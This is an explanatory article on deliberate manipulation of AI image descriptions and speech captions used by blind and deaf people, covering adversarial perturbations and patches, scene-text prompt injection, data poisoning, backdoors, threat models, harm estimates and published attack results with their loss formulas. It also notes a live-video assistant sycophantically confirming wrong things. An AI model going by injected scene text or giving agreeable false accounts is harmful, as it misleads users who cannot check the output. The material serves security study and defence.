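# Deliberate manipulation of AI-generated image descriptions and captions used by blind and deaf people

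## How AI descriptions and captions are made and delivered

Deliberate manipulation of AI-generated descriptions and captions means causing an AI system to give a false account of a picture or a sound to a person who relies on it. Blind and low-vision people use AI descriptions, which are text or speech that an AI system produces from an image, a video or a camera view. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people use AI captions, which are text that an AI system produces from speech or other sound. (Computer-vision researchers often call describing images "image captioning", which is unrelated to captioning speech.) In a 2025 American survey, about half of the blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions and about half of the deaf and hard-of-hearing users of AI captions used them every day (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026, *Innovation for Access*).

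AI systems produce false descriptions and captions by accident, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately by altering the picture, the sound, the surroundings or the model. A person who cannot see the picture or hear the speech may have no way to check the result. An attacker can exploit each stage of processing in a different way.

### From a photo to a spoken answer

Apple (2026) illustrated its new accessibility features with the example of a person with low vision who photographs an energy bill and asks how much is due. The camera records several million pixels, but most models accept pictures only up to a certain size, so the app or the server compresses the photo and shrinks it, or cuts it into tiles. This processing removes fine detail, so small print that a sighted person could read in the original may be illegible by the time the model receives it. Any tampering with the picture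 must also survive this processing to have an effect.

An image encoder, which is a neural network, then converts the picture into numbers. One example is BLIP, an image-description model that Salesforce researchers published in 2022 and that attack papers often use. It cuts a picture of 384 by 384 pixels into 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder adds one unit that represents the whole picture, which is why *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) gives a figure of 577 patches for the same model. Each patch becomes a list of numbers, and a mechanism called attention adds information from all the other lists to each one. A few patches can therefore affect how the encoder represents the entire image.

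BLIP's second half, a text decoder, writes the description one piece at a time, choosing each based on the picture and the words already written. The products that blind people now use mostly rely on larger vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. In a typical design, the numbers that represent the picture enter the same sequence as the user's question and the developer's standing instructions. No firm boundary separates instructions from other content, so the model may treat words in the picture as instructions. The model also writes a plausible continuation whether or not the picture supports it, so it can state a wrong amount on the energy bill as fluently as the right one.

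A screen reader, such as VoiceOver on the iPhone, TalkBack on Android or Narrator on Windows, delivers the description by speaking the text on the screen or sending it to a braille display. *AIDEN* (Marquez-Carpintero, Gomez-Donoso and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in a research app that runs its heavier processing on a server. The phone's operating system keeps a structured list of everything on the screen, with labels, and the screen reader works from that list. Be My AI, a description tool inside the Be My Eyes app, waits until its answer is complete before showing it, because screen readers handle text badly when it arrives one word at a time. According to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, people without a screen reader hear the answer in the app's own voice. Either way, the user usually gets no indication of how strongly the picture supports the description.

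### From speech to text on a screen

To caption a station announcement such as "Your train leaves from platform fifteen," a system starts with a microphone's measurements of changes in air pressure, commonly keeping 16,000 a second. Software divides the sound into short overlapping windows and calculates each window's energy in several dozen frequency bands. Whisper, a speech-recognition model whose weights OpenAI released in 2022, originally used 25-millisecond windows, a new one every 10 milliseconds, and 80 bands. A three-second announcement becomes a grid of 300 columns and 80 rows, or 24,000 numbers. The grid is in effect a picture of the sound, which is one reason attacks on captions and attacks on image descriptions have so much mathematics in common.

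Speech recognition, the conversion of speech to text, then works much as image description does. In Whisper, an encoder processes the grid and a decoder writes the words. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound very similar, especially on a noisy station platform, so the model chooses between them partly by what usually follows the word "platform". Live captions are harder because the text has to appear before the speaker has finished. Many systems display a first guess and revise it as more sound arrives.

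Before the caption appears, software may add punctuation and speakers' names. Some services also mask swear words. In the survey that Hanuschock and Silverman analysed, one deaf or hard-of-hearing respondent asked developers not to censor captions at all. The caption is then shown on a phone, in a meeting window or on the lens of a pair of glasses.

### The products and where their models run

Some products send the picture or sound to a company's server, and others process it on the device. This choice affects privacy and how much access an attacker can get to the model.

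Be My AI does not work offline. Its maker, Be My Eyes, which also connects blind people with sighted volunteers, sends each photo to OpenAI, whose model writes the answer. Google's newest tool, Guided Vision, launched on 1 October 2026 inside Gemini Live, the company's spoken assistant. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, reports that the tool gives real-time descriptions from a phone camera and spoken directions for aiming the camera, such as to pan right or step back. It supports phones with Android 9, which was released in 2018. Few phones of that age could run such a model, so Guided Vision almost certainly runs on Google's servers.

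The same pair of smart glasses may offer help from both people and AI. On Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses, Be My Eyes connects the wearer with people. Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation* describes group calls to trusted contacts. Be My AI does not support wearables. The AI descriptions on these glasses come from Meta's own assistant, which needs a paired phone and an internet connection.

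Other developers have moved description onto the device. Microsoft's *Enabling multimodal functionality for Phi Silica* (2025) introduced a small model that lets Narrator describe images on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a chip for AI work. Word and PowerPoint then still relied on cloud models for their alt text, the written label that a screen reader speaks in place of an image. A person could therefore receive descriptions from both a local model and a cloud model on the same computer. Envision (2026), a maker of apps for blind people, announced work with Google and the chip designer Arm to run scene description and question answering on phones with Google's Gemma 4 model.

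Microsoft's Seeing AI has long combined processing on the phone with processing in the cloud. When the app came out in 2017, Digital Trends reported that everything ran on the phone except scene description and handwriting recognition. Microsoft has since added features and an Android version, so what runs on the phone may have changed.

iOS 27, released on 15 September 2026, gives VoiceOver detailed descriptions of images and whole screens, but Apple's announcement did not specify where the model runs. In *What's new with voiceover on iOS 27?*, Ozer (2026) wrote that the descriptions in the June test version needed an internet connection, while another user in the same discussion believed that the phone did the work because the answers came so quickly. Both could be partly right, since Apple offers app developers image analysis on the device as well as models on its own servers. In the review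 *勝手に選出👑iOS 27の便利な新機能Top3*, LUCA (2026), a blind Japanese blogger, praises a feature that lets VoiceOver users save an AI description as a photo's permanent label. This feature is also relevant to manipulation, because users who save a false description will hear it each time they return to the photo.

Captions, too, may be made on the device or on a server. Google's Live Caption (2019), Apple's Live Captions (2022) and the live captions in Windows 11 (2022) all processed sound on the device at launch. Apple announced in May 2026 that iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TV would also generate subtitles for uncaptioned videos on the device. Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet produce meeting captions on servers, which the meeting's sound generally passes through anyway. Caption glasses have little computing power in the frame. XRAI Glass, software for augmented-reality glasses, depends on a phone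 app. Meta's Ray-Ban Display, on sale since September 2025, pairs with a phone and shows captions of a conversation in the lens.

The companies warn users against relying on descriptions where a mistake could hurt them. Be My Eyes rules out medicine bottles and dosages, Google rules out navigation and obstacle detection, and Apple rules out high-risk situations and medical diagnosis. Their marketing is less cautious. Apple's promotional film *All Day Long* shows a woman with low vision holding her phone over a pregnancy test while the Magnifier app announces two red lines in the result window.

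### Terms for attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or a sound, computed to make a model give a wrong output or one the attacker has chosen. It can be too faint to notice. For example, an attacker could slightly change the shade of thousands of pixels in a street photo so that the model describes a red traffic light as green, though a sighted person would still see red. An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one region, which an attacker can print and place in a scene. A patch on a glass door, for example, could lead a model to describe an open doorway.

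Parekh's attack on BLIP shows what "computed" means here. He looked for a perturbation δ, and a mask M that limits it to a few of the encoder's patches, so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ L( f(x + δ⊙M), c )

The sum runs over a small set of photographs x. The symbol ⊙ restricts the perturbation to the areas the mask allows, f is the description model, and c is the attacker's target sentence. L measures how unlikely that sentence is under the model, given the altered picture. A computer adjusts δ in small steps that each lower L, until the model would write the target sentence. Parekh used 20 photographs to calculate the perturbation, then applied it to others. The word "balloon" appeared in the description in 92% of trials with seven altered patches. For "dough", the success rate (the share of trials that produced the attacker's target output) rose from 24% with three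 patches to 86% with seven. The seven squares look like small blocks of noise in a digital file and need not be adjacent, so they differ from the kind of adversarial patch that can be printed and stuck on a wall.

This was a white-box attack, because Parekh had access to the model's weights and internals. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and study the answers, as any customer of Be My AI can. Parekh's attack was also targeted, meaning that it aimed at one chosen output. Changing "platform fifteen" to "platform two" in a caption would take a targeted attack, whereas an untargeted attack would succeed with any wrong output, including another platform number or gibberish.

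An attack transfers if it was built on one model and also works on another. An attacker might compute a perturbation on BLIP, which anyone can download, and try it on the closed model behind a commercial app. Parekh did not test this. He attacked only BLIP, and he uses "transferability" to mean that the perturbation worked on new photographs. A white-box result is therefore weak evidence that a product on a closed server is vulnerable, unless the attack is also shown to transfer. An app built on Gemma 4 is more exposed because Google publishes the weights.

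Prompt injection, which needs no such calculation, is text in the material a model processes that the model follows as if it were an instruction. For example, a flyer might include small print telling AI systems to leave its cancellation fee out of any summary. When the text is in the physical surroundings and a camera captures it, the attack is a scene-text injection. The attack succeeds if the model omits the fee, but not if it simply reads the small print aloud.

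Data poisoning means planting altered examples in the data from which a model learns. Description models learn from very large collections of images paired with text, some of which come from users. Be My Eyes, for example, has announced that its data will help train Meta's models. Someone who added many photos of one brand of painkiller labelled as another could teach a model to confuse the two. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A model with a backdoor might describe street scenes correctly but leave out the people whenever a certain yellow sticker is in view. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data or, with access to the model, by editing it directly.

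### Manipulation, ordinary error, deepfake and privacy leak

An ordinary error is a false description or caption that nobody caused on purpose. One respondent in Hanuschock and Silverman's report asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of ointment and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. Another saw a caption with the wrong date for a citizenship ceremony. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) watched eight blind and low-vision people use ChatGPT with live video and noted that its tendency to agree sometimes led it to confirm things that were wrong.

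An attack could also have produced any of these sentences. Manipulation differs from ordinary error in its cause, which seldom shows in the output. The person with the ointment caught the mistake because ointments are not chewed. A wrong but plausible dose would have given no such warning, whether it came from an accident or an attack. A false description alone is therefore not evidence of manipulation. To establish manipulation, an investigator would need the original image or recording, and perhaps the model as well.

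With a deepfake, the source material is false and the AI system describes it accurately. If a fabricated video shows a minister announcing a bank closure, a correct caption reproduces the invented words, and a hearing viewer is just as misled as a deaf one. A workable test may be whether a sighted or hearing person, given the same picture or sound, would form the same false belief. If so, the fault is in the source. A forged label on a medicine bottle is such a case, provided the description repeats the label faithfully. The faint perturbation that makes the AI system describe a red light as green is different, because a sighted person would still see a red light.

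Description tools can also leak users' private information. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues point out that blind people cannot check what is in the camera's view before the photo goes to a server, so it may include a bank statement or a bystander. In Hanuschock and Silverman's data, 60% of those who used AI descriptions would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive papers if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If the tool shared them with a technology company, only 17% of the disabled users would. Processing images on the device addresses that concern, but it also puts a copy of the model on hardware that an attacker can own and examine, which can give the attacker white-box rather than black-box access.

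## Threat models: who could attack, by what route, and when harm follows

An attacker needs access to a model, a reason to deceive someone who uses descriptions or captions, and a way to get altered material in front of that person's camera or microphone. Security researchers record these assumptions in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, controls and knows. For blind and deaf users, a threat model should also cover who else is looking or listening, because that affects how crude an attack can be without being noticed.

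### What attackers want

A fraudster who wants a payment or a password needs the AI system to make a particular false statement, such as giving a different account number for an invoice. The fraudster can send the same doctored invoice to thousands of people and profit even if it works on very few.

An abusive partner, relative or carer targets one person and has much better access than other attackers. They may know which app the person uses, where the medicine is kept and when nobody else will be at home. They may also be able to unlock the phone and perhaps save a false VoiceOver label for a photo, which doesn't require attacking a model.

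A harasser wants the description to hurt the person who receives it. Parekh made BLIP insert racial slurs, including slang terms that people use to get past filters for offensive words, into its descriptions of ordinary photographs. A seller may want a description that praises a product or leaves out a fee, but has a reputation to protect and so needs an innocent explanation if someone complains. A prankster can use any absurd description, so an untargeted attack is enough.

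These are plausible attackers rather than known offenders, and most of them have easier options than computing a perturbation. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues from real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point with a stop sign. Researchers have computed stickers that make a self-driving car misread the sign, but knocking it over takes less effort, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works.

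Someone who lives with a blind person can swap two medicine bottles without manipulating an AI description. Manipulating the description makes more sense for an attacker who is far away, who wants to reach many people, or whose victim would notice by touch that something had been moved.

### Routes and the access they need

An attacker can interfere at five places between the world and the user. The access an attack needs and the people it reaches vary greatly from place to place.

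| Route | What the attacker must control | Knowledge of the model | Who receives the false output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the scene | A sign, label, sticker or screen within the camera's view | None for written text; usually the weights of some model for a computed patch | Anyone who points a camera there and asks a relevant question |
| Image file or web page | A picture or page that the user will open | None for written text; usually the weights of the same or a similar model for a perturbation | One recipient of a message, or every visitor who requests a description |
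| Sound in a room or call | A loudspeaker nearby, a place in the call, or the recording | None for simple noise; more for a chosen false caption | Everyone who reads captions made from that sound |
| Training data or model file | Examples that a developer will collect, or the file that the developer or user installs | Some knowledge of how the developer trains or installs the model | Every user of the altered model, or only those whose input contains the trigger |
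| The service or its human workers | A staff account, a server, or the job of answering requests | None | Users whose requests pass through that account, server or person |

Placing text in the scene requires the least access. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of smart glasses, assumes an attacker who can only put text in view and does not know what the wearer will ask. The attacker cannot control who walks past, so hundreds of sighted people might see a misleading notice by a station exit before one blind traveller asks about it.

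Attacks on image files usually assume more access. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes the attacker has the full image encoder, on the grounds that anyone can download many competitive models. That assumption fits an app built on Gemma 4, but not one that sends photos to a closed model. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) assume an attacker who computes the perturbation on two to four open models, changes only the picture's pixels and never queries the model in the product.

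*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the six attacks that researchers study most with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six were relevant in practice, but researchers often assumed attackers had information that is seldom available outside a laboratory.

Parekh's web article *One Patch to Rule Them All* describes a broader attack, in which someone adds the same patch to every image that passes through a channel to mislead screen-reader users. The attack is hypothetical, as Parekh did not test it with any users. Anyone with that much control over a website could instead write false alt text, which sighted visitors would normally never see. The patch would be more useful on a platform that lets the attacker upload images but generates the descriptions itself.

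An attacker can manipulate speech captions more easily by joining a call than by playing sound in the same room. A caller can feed a prepared recording straight into the stream, whereas echoes and other voices interfere with sound from a loudspeaker in a café. One altered stream can affect every caption reader in a meeting, but the hearing participants will hear it too.

Poisoning training data is slow because the attacker has to plant examples before the developer collects them, then may wait months for a model that learned from them. The attacker also has little control over who is harmed, unless they use a backdoor and can place its trigger near a particular person. Replacing the model file on one phone is far more precise, but requires control of that phone.

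### An early test with paid workers

Before AI models could describe pictures well, some services relied on paid workers. VizWiz sent blind people's photos and questions to online workers, and Legion:Scribe had groups of workers type live captions. *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014) reported experiments on whether an outsider could pay such workers to give false answers.

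The researchers posted two jobs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, under the names of two employers. Each job paid five cents. The target job asked workers to type the text in a picture. The attack job sent workers to the target job and, in some versions, told them what to type there. 1,140 people took part, with at least 140 in each version.

In the baseline version, workers only had to do the target job honestly and report back, and 73.8% did so. In another version, the picture showed the word "fun" in handwriting so unclear that uninstructed workers most often read it as "gun", and the attack job told workers to type "sun". 75.0% completed the job, which was not statistically significantly different from the baseline, and "sun" became the most common answer.

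The researchers then used the clearly written word "length" and again told workers to type "sun". Significantly fewer people completed the job. Of those who did, 28% typed "sun" and the rest typed "length".

Services of this kind often asked several workers and took the majority answer. If a service asks three workers who all came through the attack job, and each independently has a 28% chance of typing the false word, that word wins 3 × 0.28² × 0.72 + 0.28³, or about 19% of the time. The real figure would usually be lower, because honest workers would take some of the places. But voting offers much less protection when the false answer looks reasonable, as "sun" did, because workers then follow the instruction without realising they are doing harm.

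Lasecki and colleagues tested their own transcription job, not VizWiz or Legion:Scribe, and suggested that workers might behave better if well paid to help a blind person. But a follow-up, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015), found that about a third of workers would pass on sensitive information from someone else's job, and that higher pay doubled the number. That experiment concerned leaks, so it is only a guess that higher pay would also lead to more false answers.

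Models now do much of what VizWiz workers did, but volunteers still answer video calls on Be My Eyes and people still label training examples. A dishonest volunteer can tell the caller something false without having to perturb an image.

### Who would notice the altered picture or sound

Researchers who attack image models usually require the altered picture to look normal to a sighted person. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, a targeted attack has to leave the picture "visually identical to the source". Liu and Lao enforce a numerical limit:

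‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

Here δ is again the perturbation, and the double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest change to any single colour value in the picture. If colour values run from 0 to 255, none may change by more than 16, or about 6% of the range.

Attacks usually make only small changes to an image or recording so that observers won't notice them. But a blind person alone with a picture would not see a much larger change, so an attacker could cover a third of a photo with coloured noise or write an instruction across it in large letters. Similarly, a deaf person who reads captions alone at home may not notice a hiss or a second voice on a phone call.

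An attacker who may make any change can still choose a small one, so the best unlimited attack on a given model works at least as often as the best limited one. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a stronger attacker appears to do worse in an experiment, and treat it as a sign that the researchers did not find the best attack. A success rate measured under an invisibility limit may therefore understate the danger to a blind person who is alone. It may also overstate the danger, because the researchers had access to the model's weights. Further tests are needed to tell which effect is larger.

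Gilmer and colleagues also classified attackers by how much freedom they have, from those limited to undetectable changes to those who can submit anything. They found no compelling example of a real product where an attacker would need undetectable changes. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for instance, tolerate obvious cropping because they want to see the fight. A hidden command to a voice assistant needs to sound innocent only if someone is listening. The paper does not discuss disabled users, but by the same reasoning, someone attacking a blind person who is alone could make almost any change.

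However, blind and deaf people differ greatly in what they can perceive, and they often have other people with them. Many people who use image descriptions have some sight. Someone with low vision may be unable to read the amount on an energy bill but still see a large sticker or a block of bright noise next to it. An attacker would have to be more careful, depending on the person's eye condition, the light and the magnification. There is little direct evidence on this. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) is based on interviews with 26 Americans about how they check AI descriptions, and only one of them had low vision. The other 25 were totally blind, though 12 of them could perceive light.

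Many caption users have some hearing, often with hearing aids or cochlear implants. They might notice a burst of noise, or a long caption for a short announcement, but they would have more trouble catching a change from "fifteen" to "fifty". Lipreading can help in a conversation, but not with a loudspeaker on a train platform.

Blind people can rule out some false descriptions by touch. When an app described a package as possibly an ice pop or ice cream bar, one person in *Misfitting With AI* knew from the cellophane and the shape that it was corn on the cob. Another shakes cans to tell beans from tomatoes. People can also feel the edge of a sticker that someone has added to a bottle. But they cannot check an expiry date or the total on a bill by touch, and many people need descriptions for those facts.

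People also check descriptions against what they know about the situation. A participant who used Be My AI in a familiar bar rejected its answer because it listed brands that the bar did not sell. Another doubted a description of a vending machine in a school staff room and asked a colleague, who confirmed that it was there. Context can therefore make people doubt true descriptions as well as false ones. People can also miss errors that fit the context. Seeing AI turned "10/01" on one participant's work document into a deadline of October 1, when the correct date was January 10.

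If a blind person is alone, an attacker can deceive them with a believable description even when a sighted person would notice that the picture had been altered. Most attack research measures how visible the change to the picture is, and researchers pay much less attention to whether a listener would believe the resulting description.

Attackers need to conceal a manipulation when other people could notice it. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* checks shirt colours with the driver who picks them up, and others ask family members about important documents. The paper also cites earlier research in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people checked doubtful sound alerts with hearing people they trusted. A volunteer on a Be My Eyes call would see an obvious sticker through the phone's camera. For attacks on sighted wearers of smart glasses, Li and colleagues considered text in a foreign language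 and fluorescent text that people tend to overlook. An attacker might use the same methods against a blind person on a busy street.

Someone may also inspect the image after the attack. A saved photo covered in noise is good evidence for the police or the app's developer, while an error caused by a faint perturbation may pass for an ordinary one. Gilmer and colleagues note that a less noticeable attack gives the attacker better deniability and may keep working for longer. A seller or an abusive partner, whom the victim can identify, has more reason to care about deniability than a fraudster who operates from another country under a false name.

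### From a successful attack to harm

A false description causes most kinds of harm only if the user believes it and acts on it. One way to put the steps together is:

harm per exposure = s × (1 − d) × a

An exposure occurs each time the system processes the altered material for a user. The success rate, s, is the chance that the attack then produces the intended output. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the user or the device detects the falsehood in time, and a is the chance that a user who has not detected it acts on it harmfully. Together, s, d and a determine the chance that one exposure leads to a harmful act.

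Suppose a fraudster sends out an invoice designed to make a vision-language model misread the account number. Suppose also, for illustration, that the attack succeeds 60% of the time, the recipient or the app catches half of the false numbers, and half of the remaining recipients pay. The chance of harm is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so 1,000 exposures would lead to about 150 payments to the fraudster. If the app also compared the number with last month's invoice, and this raised the share of false numbers caught to 90%, the chance would fall to 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03, or about 30 payments, even though the attack would still fool the model 60% of the time.

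A laboratory success rate measures only s, because nobody in such an experiment relies on the output. It also depends on what the researchers count as success. Liu and Lao compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open vision-language models, each pair consisting of one answer to the original picture and one to the altered picture. The attack disturbed the answer in 66.4% of pairs, according to an automatic comparison of the wording. A language model acting as judge rated the change as substantial or complete in 46.6%. Some of the attacker's intended content appeared in only 50 pairs (0.756%), and the attacker's phrase appeared word for word, or nearly so, in two (0.030%).

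A prankster might use 46.6% as the success rate, but a fraudster who needs an exact account number would have to use 0.030%. With d and a still at 0.5, the fraudster's chance of causing harm would be about 1 in 13,000 per exposure. The limit on visible changes applied throughout, so an attacker who could ignore it might succeed more often.

The system also makes errors without any attack. If a model misreads 10% of invoices anyway, an untargeted attack that raises this to 60% causes only the additional 50 percentage points. Subtracting these baseline errors matters less for targeted attacks, since a model is very unlikely to produce a fraudster's account number by accident.

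The three factors also affect one another. One attack might work 90% of the time but produce such strange sentences that users catch 95% of them. If half of the deceived users act, the chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.02. A second attack might work only 20% of the time but produce believable sentences, of which users catch 10%. If half of the deceived users again act, the chance of harm is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09. The second attack would be about four times as likely to cause harm, even though it would look much weaker in a laboratory test that measured only how often each attack works.

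Either the person or the device can detect a false statement. If each independently caught 30% of them, together they would catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. They may well miss the same ones, though, because a believable amount on a bill is hard for either to recognise as false. To prevent harm, detection also has to come before the person relies on the statement. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* asked Be My AI for the extension number of a work phone, then dialled it and reached the school counsellor. The call exposed the error before the participant's family had the wrong number for emergencies. Someone who finds a fraudulent payment on next month's bank statement has detected it too late to reduce the harm.

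Comparing two apps can make a user suspect an error without showing which app is correct. When one participant photographed a room, TapTapSee and Seeing AI gave conflicting labels for the same object, "clock" and "hat", and the participant did not know which was right.

The chance of acting, a, depends on what the person uses the tool for. Several people in *Misfitting With AI* kept to low-risk tasks or to questions whose answers they roughly knew, which lowers a. A person who has to pay a bill today and has nobody to ask may have little choice but to act. Failing to act counts too, for example when a false "the path is clear" stops someone from checking for stairs. The formula also gives every harmful act the same weight, so a small overpayment counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. An estimate of total harm therefore also needs the number of exposures and the severity of each outcome.

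Harassment does not fit the formula well. A racial slur in the description of a family photo can hurt as soon as the screen reader speaks it, even if the listener knows at once that someone has tampered with the picture. Detecting the tampering does not prevent the harm, and no further act is needed to cause it, so the chance of harm is close to s alone.

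## Laboratory attacks on image files

An attacker who controls an image file can adjust every pixel before posting or sending it. Researchers with access to a model's weights have altered photos so that, in most trials, the model described them with a short, unrelated sentence the researchers had chosen. Attacks on models whose weights they could not access worked much less often, and several of the highest published success rates come from studies that counted any wrong description as a success.

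### Computing a change that produces a chosen sentence

Suppose an attacker wants a model to describe a photo of a red traffic light with the sentence "The light is green." With the weights in hand, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

minimise L( f(x + δ), c ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

As in Parekh's attack, f is the model, c is the target sentence and L measures how unlikely that sentence is. But this version alters all of a single photo, x, rather than a few patches in many photos, and it cannot change any colour value by more than ε.

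The model writes in pieces, so L is a sum over the pieces of the target:

L = −Σ log P( cᵢ | x + δ, q, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁ )

P is the probability that the model writes piece cᵢ next, given the altered photo, the user's question q and the pieces already written. L is close to zero when every piece is almost certain. To reduce L, a computer works out whether to raise or lower each colour value. It changes all the values slightly, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats the process. A picture of 384 by 384 pixels has 442,368 colour values, so many changes too faint to see can add up to a large effect on the output.

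Longer target texts are harder to produce because the model has to get every word right. Suppose a model picks words at random according to their probabilities, and an attack raises the probability of each target word to 95%. The model would then produce a ten-word sentence in full about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but a 40-word description only about 13% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) that their attack works less well as the target gets longer.

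In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), Chen and colleagues presented Show-and-Fool, which they believed was the first attack on image description. They tried to make models produce either a complete sentence of their choice or a description containing certain keywords, and reported high success rates with image changes that people could not see. Newer designs have since replaced the models they attacked. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) considered description models harder to attack than purely visual ones, because each word depends on the words before it.

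When Wang and colleagues tried a standard version of the basic method on LLaVA, an open vision-language model, it failed to produce the chosen outputs. They attributed this partly to the step that pulls values back to the limit, which causes sudden jumps in the calculation. They replaced that step with a smooth function that always stays within the limit, and the attack then worked on LLaVA and three other open models.

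### Attacking only the image encoder

The part of the model that writes the description never receives the picture itself, only the numbers that the image encoder makes from it. If an altered photo of a tank produces the same numbers as a photo of an ambulance, the model will describe an ambulance. An attacker can therefore leave the sentence out of the problem altogether:

minimise D( v(x + δ), v(t) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

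Here v is the encoder, t is a picture of what the attacker wants the model to describe, and D is the distance between the two sets of numbers. An untargeted attack has no t, so the attacker moves the numbers as far as possible from those of the original photo. Neither attack requires the text decoder or the user's question.

*Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used this approach against two older models. In *I See Dead People* (2023), Lapid and Sipper applied it to ViT-GPT2, then the most-used description model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The model described their altered copy of Grant Wood's painting *American Gothic*, which shows a man and a woman, as a table covered in stuffed animals.

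Lapid and Sipper tested 1,000 photos and scored how well each description fitted its picture. At the strictest limit, an untargeted attack lowered the average score from 0.273 to 0.166. They used the same score for targeted attacks, where the descriptions also became less accurate, but it doesn't measure how often they reached the target. The altered photos also worked against the copy of ViT-GPT2 that Hugging Face ran on its own servers, but that was the same model, so this is not evidence that the attack transfers to a different one.

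Attacking only the image encoder also takes much less computing than attacking the whole model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* examines four vision-language models in which the encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On one, Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds on a data-centre chip, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

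However, the attacker needs a suitable target picture, and the model's description may convey only its gist. A fraudster could use an invoice with a false account number as the target, but the altered file would have to match it closely enough for the model to read every digit. The encoder-only experiments used ordinary photographs, for which a general description such as "an ambulance" is enough.

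### Attacking a model without its weights

A black-box attacker cannot calculate how to change each pixel, so has to search by trial and error. *AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of slightly altered copies of a photo. It makes each new copy by adding part of the difference between two copies to a third. It keeps the new copy if the model's description now shares fewer words with the correct one, and repeats this for many rounds. To narrow the search, it alters only the half of the picture to which a description model gives most weight. *Ask, Attend, Attack* (2024) uses a similar search to steer the output towards a chosen meaning, also using only the text of the model's answers.

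Word overlap is a poor measure of harm because two captions can share few words, such as "a cyclist waits at the lights" and "a man on a bike has stopped at a red signal", yet both may be true of the same photo. An attack that submits fifty copies of an image in each of 100 rounds would also need 5,000 queries, which could cost money and alert the company that runs the service.

An attacker can avoid those queries by building the attack on an open model, called a surrogate, and hoping it also works on the model under attack. Models trained on similar material tend to represent pictures in similar ways, so a change that misleads one may mislead another. To exploit this, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained a neural network that turns a target picture into faint noise. When the noise is added to any other photo, the surrogate's encoder responds roughly as it would to the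 target. Once trained, the network can make noise for a new target almost instantly.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with 100 target pictures on two commercial models, and counted success in 31% of cases on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They gave each model the altered photo and a description of the target, and asked whether the text was highly, partially or not relevant. "Partially" counted as a success. An older attack, AttackVLM, scored only 0% to 2% on the same test, which suggests that the models seldom gave that answer by accident and that the newer attack did transfer to them. But neither model had to describe the photo, so the test does not show that the attack would make them write a false description.

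When open models wrote their own descriptions, these shifted only slightly towards the target. BLIP's descriptions scored 44.4 out of 100 for words shared with correct descriptions of the target, compared with 39.8 under AttackVLM. Much of this score comes from common words like "a" and "on". Li and colleagues, testing AICAttack, measured 73.1 for BLIP on unaltered photos from the same collection, although the two teams may have calculated the score slightly differently.

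### What the recent experiments measured

The main experiments differ so much in access and in what counts as success that their percentages cannot be ranked.

| Work | Models | Attacker's access | Pictures | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parekh | BLIP | Full weights | 50 | The target term appears | 94–96% on average, with seven patches |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA, Phi-3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-VL | Full weights | 10, in 500 combinations with questions and targets | A language model judges that the target sentence took over the answer | 78–100%, depending on model and question |
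| *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* | Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM, Phi-3.5-Vision | Encoder weights | 1,000 | A language model judges that the description fits the target picture, or no longer fits the original | 1.6–47% targeted; 93–99.8% untargeted |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | None; transfer | 100 targets | The model rates the target text at least partly relevant | 31% and 38% |
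| Liu and Lao | Four small open models | Weights of two to four of the same models | 7 | The answer changes, or the attacker's content appears | 66.4% changed; 0.756% with attacker's content |

Each target was a single term in the phrase "a picture of a …", although Parekh claims control over arbitrary descriptions. One altered photo was captioned "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", where presumably only the bottle was false. The average success rate across 11 harmless words was 52% with three patches, 84% with five and 94% with seven. Each word was tested on 50 photos, so a single photo changes that word's rate by two percentage points.

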